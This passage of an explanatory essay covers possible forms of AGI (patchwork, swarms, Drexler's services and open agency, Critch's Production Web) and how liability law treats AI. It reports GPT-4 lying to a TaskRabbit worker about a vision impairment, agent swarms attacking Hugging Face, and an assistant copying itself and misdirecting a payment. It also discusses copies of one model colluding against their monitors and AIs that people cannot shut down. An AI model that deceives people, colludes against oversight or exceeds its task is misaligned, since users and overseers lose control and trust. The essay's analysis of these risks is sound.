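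List says that only "suitably organized" collectives qualify, and a puzzle from his work with Pettit shows why organisation matters. Suppose that three AI agents vote on whether to pay a supplier, and should pay only if the invoice is genuine and the work is finished. The first agent believes both. The second believes that the invoice is genuine but the work is unfinished, and the third believes the reverse. The group votes two to one that the invoice is genuine, two to one that the work is finished, and two to one against paying. Its judgments are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. To act sensibly over time, the group needs a procedure that keeps its judgments consistent, such as voting only on the two factual questions and letting the answers decide the payment. The group may then pay an invoice that most of its members would have refused, which is one reason to treat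 its view as its own.

A collective can also be highly competent without being an agent. List describes a 1990s study in which Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, used students' multiple-choice exam results to create a hypothetical student who always gave the class's most common answer. This "plurality student" did far better than the average real one, though it has no goals and takes no actions. *Condorcet's jury theorem* explains the effect. If voters answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. The gain is smaller when voters make the same mistakes, as copies of one model may well do.

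The patchwork hypothesis covers both kinds of collective. Tomašev and colleagues imagine agents that form fully automated firms, which could be group agents. They also imagine agents that trade in markets, where prices combine scattered information although the market as a whole has no aim. The difference matters to a legislator because a group agent could in principle receive an order and carry it out, as a company does. A market cannot, so the rules have to apply to its participants and their dealings.

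Some swarms may be group agents only briefly. The assistant that moved the small firm's accounts and the group it coordinated both had a goal, a record of progress and the tools to act, but the group existed for only about an hour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a more troubling case. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, they organised themselves into teams without being told to, divided up the work and called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm", and some made sacrifices for the common cause. The division of labour is stronger evidence of a group agent than the label, because it suggests that the agents were working from a shared plan, while the models had read plenty of human writing about swarms and may have taken the label from there.

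### What stronger models change

The patchwork hypothesis was easiest to defend when every agent was obviously limited. In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no single model came close to having all the abilities that AGI requires, and that most could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. That figure is now well out of date. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which cited the *Financial Times*. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. He still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. Both sides were arguing about how general one company's model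 had become, not about whether AGI would emerge from a network of narrow agents.

In the skill game, pooling adds little once one agent's set contains nearly every skill. A million instances of such a model would be a swarm but not a patchwork. Genewein and colleagues accordingly place the collective after AGI. In one of their scenarios, agents that are already general combine into automated corporations and other group agents, and superintelligence emerges as a result. The patchwork paper already allowed for this order of events. The Russian technology site iXBT reported on 1 December 2026, in *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, that the paper accepts that AGI may arrive as one universal model, and that there is no convincing evidence yet of a collective with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence.

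One reply is that specialists will remain cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to hold, by a smaller margin, even if frontier models become much less expensive. But the saving may not cover the cost of sorting the tasks. If the price of the frontier model in the earlier example fell from $1 to 12 cents a task, it would do all 1,000 tasks for $120, while the mixture would cost $122, including sorting. Even where specialists stay cheaper, the saving would explain why firms use many agents, but not why general ability would appear first in the group. A firm that sends its easy tasks to a specialist still has a general model for the hard ones.

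The reply based on scale is stronger because it does not require the agents to be narrow. Understanding AI describes swarms as a new way to turn computing power into performance. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and splitting a job among many instances gets around that limit and saves time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said that the company now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and rewards them for reaching objectives together. In 2020, Ngo had considered this kind of training fairly likely. It remains difficult. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that agents in training easily slip into working separately, and that adding agents brings only about half the gain of letting one agent reason for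 longer.

Scale supports a swarm of generalists, but the original patchwork needs a different defence. The best may be that its members have access to different things. Tomašev and colleagues say an agent's contribution includes what it is in a position to do as well as what it knows how to do, and they expect people to supply some of what agents lack, such as legal standing or an established relationship of trust. Better training would not remove these differences. A model might understand banking, medicine and tax law better than any human expert and still be unable to open a particular hospital's records or sign a filing that requires a licensed accountant. A network of agents and people from the hospital, the bank and the accountancy firm could do all of those things, though no single member could.

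## The view that there will be no single thing to point to

Someone could in principle list the members of a patchwork AGI, even if the list changed every hour, but if AGI is a formless distributed system, there is no clear point at which to stop listing its parts. General ability would belong to an economy of programs, companies and people, much as the ability to build an airliner belongs to an industry rather than to any one engineer.

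### Services that build services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, gave the most detailed defence of this view. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from tasks people want AI to do, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or designing a spacecraft, and treats each as a service. Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), and says that "comprehensive" is in effect the "general" in AGI. Together the services could do anything an AGI could, at a superhuman level, without any of them being a general agent.

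Each service has a bounded task and a limited amount of time and computing power. Drexler's standard example is a program that translates French into English. It might translate better if it knew a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry, and Drexler thinks it could have superhuman knowledge of all three and still be safe. If its developers train it for both quality and low cost, they will remove whatever does not help it translate the text it is given, including any planning for the future. He compares it to a race car, which is built for speed and cannot carry a busload of passengers.

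No fixed set of services would cover every task, so a general system needs a way to make more of them. Drexler treats the development of new services as a further set of services. If a hospital wanted a program to schedule its operating theatres, one service would interpret the request and ask questions. Others would design, build and test the program, and others would monitor it in use, so the program would never need to rewrite its own code.

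The same idea implies that progress could become very fast. If AI can eventually speed up every task that people do, it will also speed up AI research, which consists of such tasks. Drexler places this feedback loop in the research industry as a whole, whereas older accounts of an "intelligence explosion" placed it inside one agent that keeps improving itself.

Drexler gives several reasons to doubt that a collection of services this capable would behave like one agent. Instrumental convergence applies to goals that reach into the indefinite future, and a service with an hour to finish a task gains nothing from computers that would arrive next week. There is also no standard way to combine the goals of several agents into one. Services can compete or criticise one another's work, and a client who distrusts one can ask its rival. A fixed translation function cannot negotiate contracts, which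 is how Wentworth and Lorell's committee members merge into a single agent.

Drexler argues that different systems could automate different parts of cancer research while physicians, regulators and patients kept their present powers. Biomedical research is already divided into laboratory techniques, modelling, clinical trials, budgeting and review. He says nobody would organise the work as in the well-known thought experiment where a superintelligent agent, told to cure cancer, steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on.

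Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects someone to build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, since good enough services would make that easier. But he forecasts that general capability would come before general agents, and that people could use it to contain the agents when they came. His forecast leaves open who would own the services. If one company ran nearly all of them, a regulator would still know which company to approach, even though there would be no single AI to inspect.

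### The pull towards integration

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several discussions of the model with Drexler, Ngo agreed that services would probably take over most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

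If AI services were used to build a factory, those that each did one small task, such as sizing pipes or pricing steel, would be easy to keep within bounds, but something would have to combine thousands of their answers. A service that could plan the whole project would look much like an agent, because it would need to understand suppliers, officials and markets and pursue a result over several years.

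Ngo also doubted that intellectual work divides neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. He accepted that an AGI might have modules, but thought it would be uncompetitive to require that people specify, or even understand, what each module does. Without that requirement, Drexler's model becomes empty, because every lobe of a human brain would count as a service.

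Even where tasks can be divided, many need the same abilities, so it may be cheaper to build one system that has those abilities and learns new tasks quickly. Competition would also favour a single system, much as Gwern argues that it favours agents over tools. Once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. Its narrow AIs might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

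Drexler's report gives a partial answer. It argues that decision-makers gain little by giving up strategic choices, because AI advisers could offer them excellent options and choosing among these takes moments. Senior people also tend to hold on to their authority. That is true in most boardrooms, but an executive who always takes the first option is no longer using that authority.

Later developments in AI supported Ngo's case. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, points out that the report neglected *foundation models*, which a developer trains once on very broad data and then adapts to many uses. The report had left the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy, but one model turned out to be able to translate, write code and give legal advice.

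### The open agency

In *The Open Agency Model* (February 2023), Drexler divides labour by role rather than by model. Some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, people use those criticisms to choose a plan, and further agents carry it out in small steps with budgets and deadlines. Separate monitors report on the results. The goal comes with a request, and the organisation discards most of the plans it receives. Drexler accepts that one agent may be best for driving a car or playing a board game, where decisions come quickly, but he thinks an agency suits work such as developing a drug, which takes many skills over a long period.

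Under this scheme, a highly capable general model could fill each role, and the same model could even fill all of them, since "division of labor does not imply division of competence". This answers the objection about foundation models but brings back the question about copies. If every instance of a model had the same hidden goals, a planner and its critic built on that model might cooperate against their users. Drexler's defence, which he repeats in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, is to give the models opposed roles and different training, and to limit communication between them.

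One reader of the 2023 proposal thought an agency would decide too slowly to stop a hostile AI, and that its members would face strong pressure to seek larger budgets even if each was well behaved. A defender of the proposal guessed that checking every answer against those of other models would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. Customers who would have to pay for a serious mistake might accept that, but others would have a reason to skip the checks.

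The *Framework*, which appeared by January 2026, describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity" and compares the agency with the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, where no one person understood everything. It cites the spread of systems with many components and software that coordinates them as support for the services model. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, also credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as interacting services.

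This view is about half right. Companies do assemble AI products from many parts, but more and more of those parts are general models that work for long periods with little supervision. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were plainly not keeping to bounded tasks. Drexler's architecture works better as advice on how to build AI than as a prediction of how companies will build it. If following the advice costs several times as much as ignoring it, legislators may have to require it.

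### Intelligence that grows like a city

Drexler's agency still has a client who sets the task, but in the social version of the view nobody needs to set one. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city" rather than as a single mind.

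They argue from history that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy allowed institutions to coordinate for longer than any member lived. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, so the system was in a practical sense more intelligent than the scribe.

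In this view, the units are "centaurs", combinations of people and AIs that form and dissolve. One person may direct many agents and, later the same day, be one of many people served by a single AI. Agents can also split into copies and merge the results. Because these combinations keep changing, a boundary that an inspector draws around one could be wrong within an hour.

Evans and colleagues conclude that the idea of one enormous mind leads to policies "aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist". *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) argues that it is misleading to picture one company developing AGI under a few decision-makers, even if progress is rapid. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026) warns that speculative writing about AGI is more likely to mislead clever people than to guide public action.

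The history supports the forecast less well than it first appears to. People had to cooperate because they could not enlarge their brains or copy what they knew into someone else's. AI developers can do both with their models, so they have an alternative to cooperation that the Sumerians lacked. The charge against policymakers is also too broad. In his proposal for testing models before release, Amodei imagines a country of minds rather than a single one. The charge applies better to a law that takes effect only when somebody announces that an AGI has arrived.

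### Harm with nobody in charge

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch described how AI might go wrong without anyone wanting it to. A "robust agent-agnostic process" tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if one person stops to look in a window, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

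His main example is the "Production Web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back lose business. The automated firms trade mostly with one another, faster than banks or regulators can follow. Their goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove in court that the firms have harmed anyone. Eventually the firms use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as drinkable water and farmland. By then, people depend on the firms too heavily to shut them down.

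Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. The ending is the same because competitive pressure acts as a control loop, rewarding whoever automates next. Aligning or closing down one AI or company would therefore not be enough. Critch recommends giving the agents strong preferences against pushing people aside, and also working on the competitive pressure itself.

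The story is weakest where it deals with the owners. If each firm's AI served its shareholders, it would have no obvious reason to leave them without water, so the disaster seems to need AIs that already have the wrong goals. Critch does give them such goals. The firms' true objectives lie in opaque networks trained for productive business practices, and their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. But owners can also harm outsiders or one another even when every AI does what its owners want, just as fishing fleets have done by overfishing shared waters.

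Differing values among the agents would make the problem harder, because one agent's refusal to help a company do harm protects the public only if the company cannot turn to another agent. Suppose that 95 out of 100 available agents would refuse to help a company hide a safety defect. If the company asked them one at a time, in random order, it would on average find a willing one at about the seventeenth attempt.

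### One model on many machines

Large AI systems are already spread over so much hardware that they can seem to have no location. Llama 3.1, a model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion numerical weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, but the Nvidia chips Meta used hold only 80 gigabytes each, so Meta ran the model on 16 chips in two machines. The eight chips in the first machine each calculated a share of every layer in the first part of the network. They combined their results and passed them to the second machine, which calculated the remaining layers.

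Other designs spread a model further. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the same year, contains many sub-networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each word or fragment of a word. Its developer described a set-up in which 32 chips processed the user's text and a separate group of 320 generated the reply. Most chips in the second group held a single expert for each layer. Work on an answer therefore moved from the first group to the second before the user saw a word of it.

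A conversation can also move to different chips between messages. The model does not ordinarily change during a conversation. The application stores the text so far and sends it again with each new message, so any group of chips with the same weights can take over. Moving the stored intermediate calculations too saves time, but the new chips can also recompute them from the text.

Training is harder to spread out. Usually, thousands of chips each work on different examples and pool their corrections to the weights after every step, over very fast connections. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers tested a method called DiLoCo, in which eight groups of chips each took 500 steps on their own before pooling their corrections. On the small models they tried, it worked about as well with 500 times less communication. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1,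 a model with 10 billion weights. The computers came from 30 providers, and up to 14 machines on three continents worked at once.

Training INTELLECT-1 took an estimated 6 × 10²² calculations, and training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, roughly 600 times as many. These figures use a standard estimate of six calculations per weight for each fragment of training text. The largest developers spread their training over fewer and better-connected sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated link between new sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, about 700 miles apart, so that they could work on the same model.

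Spreading the computing across many machines does not remove the decision-maker. DeepSeek's 320 chips all contribute to one calculation, and none makes a separate decision. INTELLECT-1's 30 providers produced one file of weights, using a procedure that one company designed. Distribution matters more for enforcement, because a court that ordered one provider to switch off its computers might only slow the work, and the other providers could be in countries where the order had no force.

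### Rules for roles, markets and institutions

If AGI had no stable boundary, the law would need something steadier to attach duties to, and Evans and colleagues suggest roles. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury must do, whoever fills those roles. Similarly, a law could require an independent checker for any AI able to approve a company's payments, whichever models did the two jobs. That rule would have covered the small firm whose assistant sent money to the wrong account, even though the assistant's 20 copies existed for only an hour.

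Rules for markets would deal with pressures that no participant controls. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to Critch's idea, argued in a comment as tkgilbert that the structure of a market explains such failures better than the actions of particular firms. He would ask whether there are monopolies or unions and where regulation fits in. The Production Web also exposes a gap in competition law. Critch notes that antitrust policy is guided by consumer welfare, and by that measure an industry that sells cheap goods looks healthy even while it pushes people out of every decision. A country that acted alone could lose the industry to its neighbours, as happens in the version of the story with stricter governments.

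Those who oversee these systems would also need oversight. Evans and colleagues propose that governments run AIs with explicit values, such as due process, to check the AIs of companies and of other branches of government. A labour department's AI might audit a firm's hiring software for discrimination. Without such AIs, they think, a securities regulator would have to rely on business school graduates with spreadsheets to catch collusion between trading systems. The Australian report *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes a related arrangement, in which general-purpose agents take part in "polycentric governance", from one in which the operator tightly restricts what the agents may do. The first arrangement is the relevant one for a system with no boundary, because an operator can restrict only what it controls.

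These rules have a drawback for anyone who has already suffered a loss. Designing the market well does not establish whom the owner of the small firm can sue, and the owner cannot collect damages from a role. The rules could also fail if the view behind them is wrong. A unified agent could fill the posts of planner, critic and auditor with copies of itself and still meet every formal requirement, so the law would also have to limit how many roles one model or company may hold at once.

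## Whether it would have a body, and how lawmakers guessed wrong before

A unified agent, a swarm or a formless system could each exist purely as software or work through machines that move. Lawmakers have already had to guess which. In February 2017, more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Parliament called for new laws on autonomous machines and assumed they would be robots.

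### The smart robots of 2017

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a resolution, not a law. In it, members asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose rules for the technology they could foresee over the next 10 to 15 years. They wanted a common definition of a "smart robot" that took five characteristics into account:

- it gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings
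- it learns from experience and interaction (an optional criterion)
- it has "at least a minor physical support"
- it adapts its behaviour to its surroundings
- it is not alive in the biological sense.

The third item, which requires physical support, contains the guess about form. A robot lawnmower that maps a garden and avoids obstacles could meet the definition. A language model that drafts contracts and writes software for millions of people would not, unless the servers it runs on count as physical support. If they do, the requirement excludes nothing.

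Parliament also wanted an EU register of advanced robots. It asked the Commission to consider giving each robot a number linking it to a compensation fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had paid into the fund and how much it covered. The idea was inspired by car insurance and suits machines that leave a factory one at a time, but it works badly for software. When the assistant that moved the small firm's accounts made 20 copies of itself for an hour, a registrar could have argued for adding 20 entries, one or none.

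The last and most controversial option that Parliament asked the Commission to study was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they caused. Members reasoned that existing law traces harm to a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. A robot that learned from its own experience might do something none of them could have foreseen, and the victim might then have nobody to claim from. For the time being, Parliament insisted that a human must be responsible, and it suggested that whoever trained a robot should bear more of the liability the longer the training had lasted.

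In spring 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics opposed legal personality for robots in an open letter to the Commission. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote the letter, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). Euronews (2018) quotes the signatories as calling the new status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They thought that science fiction and sensational press announcements had distorted Parliament's picture of robots, and that the status could breach human rights law.

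They also argued that it would let manufacturers avoid responsibility, as MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) reports. This objection is strong, because a robot would have only the money somebody put into its fund. A company could pay in a small sum and leave victims to claim against the robot. Parliament had asked the Commission to consider limited liability for manufacturers and owners who contributed to such a fund.

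The EU never created electronic persons, although some scholars now propose legal personality for software agents. Its wider plan for liability rules also faltered. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) recounts that people expected an AI Liability Directive to fill the gaps Parliament had identified, but the Commission withdrew its draft in the second half of 2025 amid worries about over-regulation.

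By then general-purpose AI had arrived without a body, as apps, websites and interfaces that other programs could call. Parliament had given software some attention. The resolution mentions bots, automated decisions about individuals, and machines that choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude contracts, which is a fair description of today's agents. Members also saw correctly that learning would make behaviour harder to predict and harm harder to trace. But they designed the definition, the register and the new legal status for robots. The mistake did little harm because the resolution was only a request. If the Commission had turned it into law as written, officials might have spent years registering machines such as robotic lawnmowers.

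### Is a body essential?

Two American law professors had already disagreed about how much bodies matter. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, describes a robot as a machine that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. This excludes a laptop with a camera, because it does not act, and a remote-controlled car, because a person does the thinking. Calo held that three qualities set robotics apart for the law: *embodiment*; *emergence*, meaning useful behaviour that nobody could have predicted in detail; and *social valence*, people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were alive.

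Embodiment matters in this account because American law had been lenient with software. Courts often refused compensation when a computer fault caused only economic loss, so hardly anyone would think of suing Microsoft because Word froze and destroyed a manuscript. Congress also protected websites from liability for what their users posted. But when faulty software physically injured someone, courts let the lawsuit go ahead. Robots would put unpredictable code, often written by many people, into machines that can break bones, and Calo expected this leniency to end.

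Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, admired Calo's article but thought it unhelpful to call any quality of a technology essential, because what seems essential depends on how people use the technology at the time. In the 1980s, people might have said that the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. In Balkin's view, physical injury stands out to lawyers because courts and Congress had already limited claims for other kinds of harm. A trading algorithm can destabilise a securities market without physically injuring anyone. Balkin therefore drew no sharp line between robots and AI agents, and expected the boundary to blur.

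Their views were closer than this suggests. Calo accepted that robots lie on a continuum, and imagined a room in which a projected figure talks to visitors and orders takeaway food on a line of credit. He thought it would take "a somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that such a system acts on the world. He also saw little reason to expect human-level AI in the foreseeable future.

Balkin's advice has held up better, mainly because it did not depend on a forecast. He also warned that old stories about artificial beings could make people too confident about what robots would be like. His examples included Pygmalion's statue, the Golem of Prague, Frankenstein and Karel Čapek's play *Rossum's Universal Robots*. Two years later, Parliament opened its resolution by referring to all four.

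### What a body gives the law

A court's work is easier when an AI system has a body. If a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist in Lyon, the accident has a location, so it is clear which police force to call. The police can impound the robot, and a registrar can give it a number. The maker's name is probably on the casing, and passers-by may have seen what the robot did.

Jurisdiction is harder to settle when a software agent empties a bank account, because the agent may run in one country for a user in another and take money from someone in a third. Courts faced a milder version of this problem in the early years of the web. Calo describes a case in which a federal court had to decide whether a Californian company could be sued in Pennsylvania because people there could open its website. The court held that an interactive site was enough, but that a site that only presented information would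 not be.

Seizing a computer achieves little if other computers hold the same weights. The agent's "maker" could be the model's developer, the firm that added the tools or the user who wrote the instructions. The only records of what the agent did may belong to the companies the victim wants to sue.

Even so, a body can give investigators false confidence. Calo points out that a robot's appearance is a poor guide to its behaviour, since a minor change in code can make it act quite unlike another robot of the same build. Balkin expected many of the most useful robots to stay permanently connected to the internet and receive data and updates from several sources. A self-driving car might brake suddenly because of a warning from another car or an update that its owner never knew about. Investigators could tell from the wreck where the harm happened, but the cause could be a program on a computer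 hundreds of miles away.

### Software becomes a product

Whether a technology has a body has had its clearest practical effect in product liability, which lets people claim for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. American courts traditionally applied it to tangible things. Calo gives the example of a mushroom encyclopedia that is wrong about which mushrooms are poisonous. A reader who relies on it and is poisoned has no product liability claim, because the information in a book does not count as a product.

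The EU has now settled much of the question by statute. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) counts software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. In the preamble, legislators explain that software counts whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription, and they treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The rules therefore cover the general models that Parliament's definition of a smart robot would have missed. They don't create electronic persons, since only people and organisations can be liable.

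Several provisions address the worries that had led Parliament to consider a new legal status. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. A manufacturer that can still update a product's software remains in control of the product. It cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was an update, or the lack of one needed for safety. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise.

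The losses that victims can claim for still reflect the old preference for physical harm. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover purely economic loss, and only individuals can claim, so the small firm whose payment went to the wrong account would have to rely on its contracts or on other national law. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

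Governments have been slow to prepare. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but only Hungary had done so by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not even published a draft by 4 December. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products too. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and a final report should follow late in 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

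In the United States, judges are deciding case by case whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida ruled on an early motion in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used the chatbot app Character.AI. The court treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. It also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the case settled before the court reached the merits, so the ruling is a trial court's preliminary view and does not bind other courts.

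OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In February 2026, a California court grouped together 12 cases over psychological harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT. OpenAI's filings there call ChatGPT a "software based service", and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that this description could defeat the product claims if the court accepts it. OpenAI also faces lawsuits in Florida over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In October it argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product at all (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those as well (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

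A recent social media case offers plaintiffs some encouragement. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube over harm to a child. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes the judge's finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content on the platform. Meta expects to win on appeal.

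The European preamble and the *Garcia* ruling both apply product liability to how software works, but not to the information or ideas it conveys. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot works by producing text. If it tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, the developer can compare the chatbot to the encyclopedia, while the user can call it a defective tool for identifying mushrooms. The developer's comparison would be less convincing if an agent had also bought the mushrooms, because it would have done more than provide information.

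### Bodies as equipment

Robots are becoming more general, largely because developers are connecting them to general models. In March 2025, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a version of its Gemini model that controls robots. The company trained it mainly on a two-armed bench robot and also adapted it to Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. A later version could transfer skills learned on one type of robot to another. The owner of such a system can replace either the robot or the AI and keep the other.

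Parliament's register would have numbered the robot, which is the replaceable part of the system. Suppose a care robot drops a patient because the general model controlling it miscalculates her weight. If the authorities impound the robot, the same model will still control robots that lift patients in other homes. The new directive handles this case better because the patient could claim against the robot's manufacturer. She could also claim against the model's developer if the manufacturer had built in or approved the model and the model made the robot defective. Either company might have to pay the full amount and then recover a share from the other. A registration number would still help investigators find the robot's owner and identify the software version it was running.

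An AI can also get physical work done without a robot, by asking or paying people to do it. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4, with some help from researchers, asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. In 2025, Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and staff from a partner company, Andon Labs, filled the shelves.

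Calo's imaginary room acted on the world in much the same way when it ordered takeaway, since somebody had to cook the meal and bring it. A hired person gives a court most of what a robot's body would: a location, a name and an act that witnesses can describe. But if an AI hired a courier to deliver a dangerous parcel, the courier might not know what was inside, or even that the customer was an AI.

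## Whether many agents do better than one

The swarm view expects AIs to divide most jobs among themselves. Developers will build them that way only if it works, and companies that use groups of agents will win customers if groups get better results than one agent. There is less reason to expect a swarm if one agent does as well for the same money. This is easier to test than most of the other points in dispute, because researchers can give the same task to one agent and to several.

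### Pooling and chains

The gain in Condorcet's jury theorem comes from judges making their mistakes independently. Suppose three such judges are each right 70% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the judges always made the same mistakes, they would be right only 70% of the time, whatever voting rule they used.

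In most groups of AIs, errors are partly correlated. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes a group is worth: n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten voters are worth about 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under 2, which is the limit however many voters are added.

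Today's models make many of the same errors. In the tests behind *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority did not always choose it. Weaker models could explain part of the shortfall by outvoting the best one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between accurate models, so voting may help less as models improve.

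Several copies of one model can still do better than one, because they may make different mistakes on the same question, and voting can correct these. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which taking the most common of one model's answers raised its score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. However, voting can't correct a misconception that every copy shares.

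Using many agents can also make results worse when each agent depends on the one before. If a job passes through 20 handovers and each succeeds 98% of the time, all 20 succeed only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). One agent working through 20 steps can also make mistakes, but it doesn't have to explain its work to another agent after each step. The calculation assumes that no bad handovers are caught. If a checker caught and repaired half of them, each handover would succeed 99% of the time and the whole chain about 82% of the time.

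Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a more general reason to expect losses. A message that an agent writes from its material cannot contain more information about the right answer than the material does. Formally, I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where Y is the answer, C is everything a single agent can read, M is the set of messages that agents write from it, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A perfect reader of C would therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader of M. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, and in such cases a team that sorts the material into short, relevant passages may do better.

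### One budget for one agent or several

Many early comparisons let the team use more computation than the single agent, so they could not separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of the extra computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from Google and MIT, gave every arrangement of agents the same tools, instructions and total budget of *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, which gave 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement.

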